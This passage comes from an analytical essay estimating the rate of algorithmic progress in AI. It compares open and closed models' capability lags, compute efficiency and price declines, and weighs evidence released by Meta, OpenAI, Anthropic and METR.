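Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated attacks that take many steps. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI,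 AISI's American counterpart, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

One reason for the longer lags may be that developers can't easily tune their models to unfamiliar tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are kept secret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a new test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for that test.

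| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Raschka, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Lee and Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
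| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Whether the lag has changed matters for the rate of progress, and the evidence conflicts. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for the period up to October 2025. The midpoints of its two periods are about 21 months apart, so the lag widened by a little over half a month a year. With compute growing in step, this would make closed developers' yearly efficiency gain about 17 per cent larger than open developers'. The change could easily be noise, since the 90 per cent interval for the newer gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the older one.

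By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag narrowed. It tracks each model that set a new record among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. That decline of more than four months a year would mean that open developers' yearly efficiency gain was about three times as large as closed developers'.

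Much of this narrowing comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, about four weeks after V3, and Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. A trend therefore shows open models catching up quickly if it starts with V3, but little change or a widening gap if it starts with R1. The tests also change over time, which adds uncertainty. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, assesses each era separately and judges Llama 2 by four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art when Meta released it.

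All these measurements also leave out capabilities that no open model has reached yet, since the lag on a task is unknown until an open model can do it. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### What four months is worth in compute

If effective compute grows 26-fold a year, four months of growth multiplies it by 26^(1/3), or about 3. Suppose the leading closed developers use ten times as much training compute as open ones, which is roughly the ratio of their overall compute budgets. Open models would then have a third of the effective compute from a tenth of the training compute, making them about 3 times as efficient per reported FLOP.

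This conclusion is very sensitive to the lag. With the six months of Epoch AI's stricter rule, the gap in effective compute is about 5-fold and open models are only twice as efficient. With the nine months typical of private benchmarks, the gap is about 11-fold and the advantage disappears altogether. (This assumes that scores on private benchmarks rise as fast, in effective-compute terms, as scores on Ho and colleagues' scale.)

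The tenfold gap is also only a round number. Epoch AI's May 2026 data include training compute for many open models, such as 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They have none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a comparison has to use older closed models. The table converts each difference in ECI score into a ratio of effective compute, using the LLaMA slope of 0.168 and a conversion rate of 24 ECI points to one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale.

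| Closed model | Open model | Ratio of training compute | Ratio of effective compute | Open model's relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 8 | 1.0 | 9× |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 104 | 1.5 | 70× |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 14 | 2.8 | 5× |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 11 | 1.6 | 7× |

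The comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B is the most useful, because the models came out two weeks apart and GPT-5 was the leading model at the time. It implies that Qwen3 was about 5 times as efficient as GPT-5, but the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and the interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 15. The ratio for Grok 4 probably reflects xAI more than closed developers in general. Kimi K2.5 benefited from nearly six more months of progress than GPT-5. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, those months account for a factor of 2.3, and adjusting for them would reduce Kimi K2.5's advantage from 7 times to about 3.

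It would be surprising if Alibaba and Moonshot had methods several times better than OpenAI's. Distillation is an obvious alternative explanation, since the reported compute leaves out the teacher model's. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute across a broad range of abilities, partly because developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build good reasoning models. But it considers a several-fold saving possible, which would include one of 3 to 5 times. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that tuning to public ones could explain some of the rest.

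Closed developers may also hold back stronger models. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the measured scores earlier with private models. If every closed developer always waited two months before releasing a model, the true lag would be two months longer than the measured one, but the growth rate would not change.

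If the delay between training and release grew, public data would understate the rate of progress. Suppose the delay grew from two months to three over a year in which the effective compute of released models grew 26-fold. The effective compute of the developers' best internal models would then have grown about 35-fold. With the same compute growth, their methods would have improved a third faster than the public record suggests, and measurements of the open–closed lag would not reveal the difference.

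### Whether compute has grown in step

According to Epoch AI, the gap in training compute between open developers and the frontier is not very large but has grown, while the lag in capability has stayed roughly constant. By the formula above, open models' efficiency per reported FLOP has therefore been rising faster than closed models'. The reason could be better methods, but it could also be more distillation or more tuning to benchmarks.

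The efficiency gain that a constant lag implies for closed developers depends heavily on how fast their training compute grew. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took almost three times as much. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year. If closed developers' compute grew 1.6-fold a year, as the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest, a constant lag would make their yearly efficiency gain 1.4 times as large as DeepSeek's. If it grew 5-fold a year, in line with the trend in the largest training runs, their gain would be less than half of DeepSeek's.

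Spending is more consistent with the faster growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But total spending doesn't show how much larger Anthropic's final training runs became.

The lag is therefore better evidence about effective compute than about efficiency. Given the lag, closed developers are unlikely to have been pulling away rapidly in capability, at least in their released models and on public benchmarks. A closed developer could still be improving its methods considerably faster than DeepSeek if its training compute was growing more slowly. The lag may have changed since Epoch AI measured it in May. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), higher than the earlier trend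 for reasoning models would have predicted.

### Price falls for open and closed models

*The Price of Progress* estimates how fast the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls. The researchers collected prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs to get the price of completing a whole benchmark. Price per token would have been misleading, since a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more to run because it uses many more tokens.

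They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of a correct answer) + β₂t

Here t is time in years and β₂ measures how fast the price falls for a fixed score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

Competition between hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it, while the price of a closed model can fall because its developer accepts a smaller margin. The researchers saw a possible case of this among models scoring 40 to 60 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly but the price of open ones did not. They therefore analysed open models separately, then removed the effect of cheaper hardware by assuming that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year.

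| Benchmark | Models | Yearly price fall | After removing hardware gains | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7–8.1× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | All | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7–18.1× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4–7.9× |

The figure of about 3 times a year is less solid than the close match between the two open-weight results makes it look, because the intervals are wide and the estimates depend on which models are included. When the researchers included every open model with a price, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware costs. They think many of those models were designed for other goals, such as speed, rather than for reaching a given score at a low price.

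The hardware correction is uncertain too. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate that chip performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year would only reduce both open-weight results to about 3.1. But Bogaart and colleagues point out that new chips can run models faster by much more than the chips' raw computing speed suggests. If so, some of the remaining threefold fall also came from hardware.

*The Price of Progress* can't show independently that the frontier improves at the same rate as open models. The researchers justify using open models by arguing that they follow the frontier with a lag of a few months, so the technical trend should be similar. The price estimate therefore relies on the lag argument, including its assumption about hidden compute. In mathematics, prices fell faster for all models than for open models alone, which could mean that closed developers' efficiency improves faster,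 that their margins shrank, or both.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that prices have fallen faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the work, gives an example. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about a 725th of the price.

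The rate was 7 to 10 times a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. An Epoch AI analysis from March 2025, based on prices per token, had found rates from 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

Prices also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the fastest price drops, which occur at the frontier, are the weakest evidence of efficiency gains.

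### Separating efficiency from hardware and margin

The price of an answer can be written as a product:

price = computation per answer × cost of computation × markup

The markup is the price divided by the cost. The yearly fall in price is the product of the yearly falls in the computation per answer, the cost of each unit of computation, and the markup. Suppose a closed model's price for a given score falls 13-fold in a year and computation gets 1.49 times cheaper. If the markup stayed constant, the computation per answer fell 8.7-fold. The computation per answer fell only 4.4-fold if the developer cut its markup from 4 to 2, but 17-fold if it raised its markup from 2 to 4. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish markups for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

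The markup can even be below 1. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, noted that investors have been funding large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their users. The cost of computation also includes the chipmaker's margin. Epoch AI notes that this margin is relatively high for Nvidia, whose chips account for most AI hardware spending.

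A new open-weight model's price can be just as hard to interpret. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But the weights weren't public yet, so no other company could offer the model for less than Moonshot did. The price also depended on speed, since Moonshot charged twice as much for a version that ran two to three times faster.

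The rate of algorithmic progress concerns training, so even a perfect measure of compute per answer would not give it. If a developer halves a model's size and doubles its training data, training compute stays the same by the rule of six, but generating each token takes half as much compute.

Open developers have moved in this direction. According to Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models, the number of training tokens per active parameter has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At constant training compute, that change alone would make models smaller by a factor of √3.1, or about 1.8, each year. If the smaller models lost no capability, this would cut the cost per token 1.8-fold a year, and another 1.8-fold yearly fall would explain the rest of the 3.2-fold result for open models on GPQA. In practice, training a small model on so much data uses compute less efficiently than the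 best balance of size and data, so developers need better methods or more compute to keep the same score.

A newer model can also take less compute to train but cost more to use, as probably happened between the two Alibaba models that MIRI compared. A study of training compute would show a large efficiency gain, while a study of prices might show none.

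## Figures and models that closed developers have released

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have released some evidence about their own efficiency, including a measured saving, an open-weight model, two stated rates and, since November 2026, OpenAI's internal measurements of pre-training. The developers know how much compute they used, so outsiders who don't can check their estimates against these releases. However, the developers rarely publish the compute figures alongside the results.

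### Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of its earlier Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company can now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

To get this figure, Meta trained a series of small models with its new recipe, which changed the architecture, the optimiser and the choice of data, and fitted a scaling law to the results. The fitted curve shows how much compute the new recipe needs to reach a given level of performance, and Meta compared that with what the old model needed. This method is better than any available to outsiders because Meta knows the compute of every run, and all the small models share one recipe, so it doesn't have to use a scaling slope from another developer.

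Outsiders can't check Meta's result. The company's text doesn't give the exact factor, the size of the small models or the measure of performance. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed.

Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, so a tenfold saving by April 2026 looks like progress of 10 times a year. Meta says it rebuilt its pre-training in nine months, which would make the rate 22 times a year. Neither figure is a good estimate of frontier progress, because Maverick was a weak starting point. Kahn (2026) describes Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud" in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise Llama 4's published benchmark scores.

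If the leading developers could have matched Maverick with a fifth of its compute in April 2025, and Meta caught up with them a year later, then catching up accounts for a factor of 5 in Meta's tenfold gain, and the leaders themselves improved only twofold. If they would have needed half of Maverick's compute, they improved fivefold. A large catch-up factor is plausible, since Meta spent the intervening year hiring researchers from its rivals, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Muse Spark still trailed the leaders on some tests, scoring 89.5 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, against 92.7 to 94.3 per cent for the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

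Meta also says that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". If so, Meta did more than catch up with open-weight developers. But those models don't include OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's, so the comparison can't show how efficient Meta is relative to those companies.

The tenfold figure covers only pre-training. Meta also published curves showing that Muse Spark's success rate rises smoothly with more reinforcement learning, but it measured that training in steps. Without the number of operations per step, outsiders can't add the reinforcement learning to the compute total.

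### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score. The estimate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold over five years.

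Comparing two OpenAI models avoids the problem that makes the Muse Spark figure a poor guide to the frontier, because OpenAI was a leading developer in both years. One weakness is that OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a stronger model, whose compute the comparison leaves out. If distillation accounted for a factor of 10 in the total compute saving, the estimated yearly gain falls to between 1.3 and 3.2 times. If it accounted for a factor of 30, about what DistilBERT saved, the range falls to between 1.0 and 2.5 times, and the low end implies almost no progress.

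Test-targeted data has a similar effect. MMLU appeared a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI couldn't have prepared GPT-3 for it. Five years later, every developer knew the format and could buy or generate exam-style training data. Such data reduces the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score, but it may help much less on tasks that don't resemble exams. Part of the newer model's advantage also comes from reasoning before it answers.

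We can't tell from a single benchmark how much of the gain is general. The comparison is also weak evidence about large runs. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and some methods may save more compute at larger scale. OpenAI may also have kept its best methods out of a model that anyone can study. I therefore expect that distillation and targeted data make the estimate too high, while the small scale and OpenAI's secrecy make it too low, by amounts that nobody outside OpenAI can measure.

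### Anthropic's stated rates

In a 2025 essay, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes at length, Dario Amodei guesses that algorithmic progress is now "maybe ~4x/year". He writes that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same result for less money. He says many are small (about 1.2x), some are medium-sized (about 2x) and a few are very large (about 10x). His team published a paper in 2020 that estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. Amodei says progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and that the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account".

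It isn't clear whether Amodei's guess includes hardware. His examples are in dollars, and he mentions that new chips have the same effect as better methods. If the fourfold figure includes chips whose performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, everything else accounts for only about 2.7 times. The passage contains no data from Anthropic's models to support either reading.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei also counts some gains twice. Suppose Anthropic's chips run at 60 per cent of peak speed, and this drops to 40 per cent when the company connects more of them. If engineers then get it back to 60, Amodei might record a multiplier of 1.5. But an outsider who measures compute in FLOP already counts the extra operations as compute growth, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the gain twice. In Byrnes's second example, engineers make a less precise number format work on new chips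 and save a factor of 1.3. One gain of each kind in a year would account for about half of the fourfold gain.

Byrnes also finds the rate implausible over a long period, since improving 4 times a year for seven years gives a total gain of about 16,000 times. I think this objection is weaker, because Amodei says that progress sped up after 2020. If the rate was 1.68 times a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 in 2025, the total gain over seven years is only about 330 times. Commenters suggested a similar reading to Byrnes, who thought it too charitable.

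Anthropic's other stated rate, 3x a year, appears in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will add safeguards to more capable models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic calls the figure an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning for it. The figure covers post-training, so it matches the usual pre-training rate of about 3x a year only by coincidence and does not confirm it. If both rates were right and the gains multiplied, the combined rate would be 8x or 9x a year.

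### OpenAI's pre-training losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, proposes that developers use pre-training loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. As a first step, it releases OpenAI's own measurements, which are more useful than a stated rate of progress. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

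*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because loss approaches a floor, each further reduction of 0.01 requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. The logarithm of effective pre-training compute must therefore have grown more than seven times as fast after February 2026 as before.

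Without compute figures, a lower loss, like a higher benchmark score, could come from either a larger run or a better method. The losses still give reason to question some outside estimates. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, 2.7 times a year, GPT-5.2 should have needed only about a fifteenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is possible if OpenAI chose a small model and relied on reinforcement learning for the rest of its capability. But if GPT-5.2's pre-training took as much compute as GPT-4's, OpenAI made no algorithmic progress on this measure between the two models.

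Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which changed how text is split into tokens. This could hide some of the progress. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96, an increase more than half as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. In addition, a model could get better at predicting web text or books without getting much better at predicting OpenAI's code.

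GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If OpenAI published the pre-training compute of these two models, the ratio of the two figures would be a direct estimate of its pre-training progress between them, with no need for a slope to convert a difference in loss into compute.

The sharp acceleration in 2026 may reflect OpenAI's history more than the pace of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, along with much more compute. If the faster rate held until November, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years since GPT-3.5. This average is twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one, and on gw's account it is the fairest of the three rates.

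Loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. If these are ECI points, as their size suggests, the gap is equivalent to a 230-fold increase in effective compute on the LLaMA slope. Since o3's reinforcement learning probably added little compute, nearly all of that increase would count as algorithmic progress.

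Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the capability growth that loss does not capture in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier did, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, an estimate of progress based on loss alone misses about half of the growth in capability.

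### METR's access to Anthropic's compute data

METR has seen some of the data that outsiders lack. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. Anthropic also shared a private version of its August risk report, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes.

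METR asked whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its findings are also relevant to efficiency. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

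This is the best public evidence that a leading developer's efficiency gains have sped up, because the people who drew that conclusion had seen the compute figures. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who says more generally that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

This evidence isn't enough to estimate a rate of algorithmic progress. If Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 26-fold a year, the frontier average on Ho and colleagues' scale, while its training compute grew 5-fold, then its efficiency was improving about 5-fold a year. If capability growth then sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's estimate when it includes other developers' models, the efficiency gain rises to 19-fold a year. At a factor of 1.9 it would be nearly 100-fold, which is hard to believe and suggests that the LLaMA slope doesn't apply to these models.

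One company can also speed up without the whole frontier doing so. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compares the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration's start in late 2025.

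Readers can't weigh these explanations against the compute data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### How companies probably measure their gains, and what they could publish

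Tom Davidson of Forethought has tried to work out how companies calculate their efficiency gains internally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he imagines a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company finds that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Its efficiency gain is therefore 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that the rumours he hears of tenfold annual gains come from calculations like this.

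The result measures frontier progress, but Davidson wants to know whether AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate without more chips. For that question, the calculation overstates the gain if new methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. He therefore suggests a second calculation, in which the company runs the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

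Davidson expects the difference to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. A rough test is the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM depends unusually strongly on scale. If compute tripled over a year, measuring the gain from such a method after the full year would inflate it by a factor of 1.5, while measuring after four months would inflate it by a factor of only 1.15.

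He calls on AI companies to publish the data behind these calculations. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and his colleague James Tillman also argue that the companies should release what they already know. The data matter to anyone who models such an acceleration, which occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than any other input.

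A useful disclosure would give the compute and score of every training run for an old and a new recipe, each trained at several sizes. Several sizes are needed because the compute saving can change with scale. If the new recipe's slope is 5 per cent steeper than the old one's, a threefold saving at 10²¹ FLOP becomes a 4.8-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows what each part of such a release would add.

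| What the developer would publish | What outsiders could then estimate |
|---|---|
| Old recipe at four or more sizes, with compute and scores | The developer's own slope, instead of one from LLaMA |
| New recipe at the same sizes | The efficiency gain, and whether it grows with scale |
| Scores before and after reinforcement learning, with its compute | Separate gains for pre-training and post-training |
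| Compute used to train any teacher model | How much of the gain comes from distillation |
| Scores on private tests as well as public ones | How much comes from targeting benchmarks |

Meta's experiment for Muse Spark has roughly this form, so the company could fill in much of the first two rows by publishing the numbers behind its curves. OpenAI's losses would be a good measure of performance for the same rows if the company also published the corresponding compute figures.

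Developers worry about helping competitors, and Pachocki acknowledges that even the losses give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But a company could publish the first two rows without revealing how much compute it uses, by calling its smallest run 1 and reporting the others as multiples of it. Outsiders could still calculate the efficiency gain exactly, because dividing every compute figure by the same number changes neither the slope nor the ratio between two recipes.
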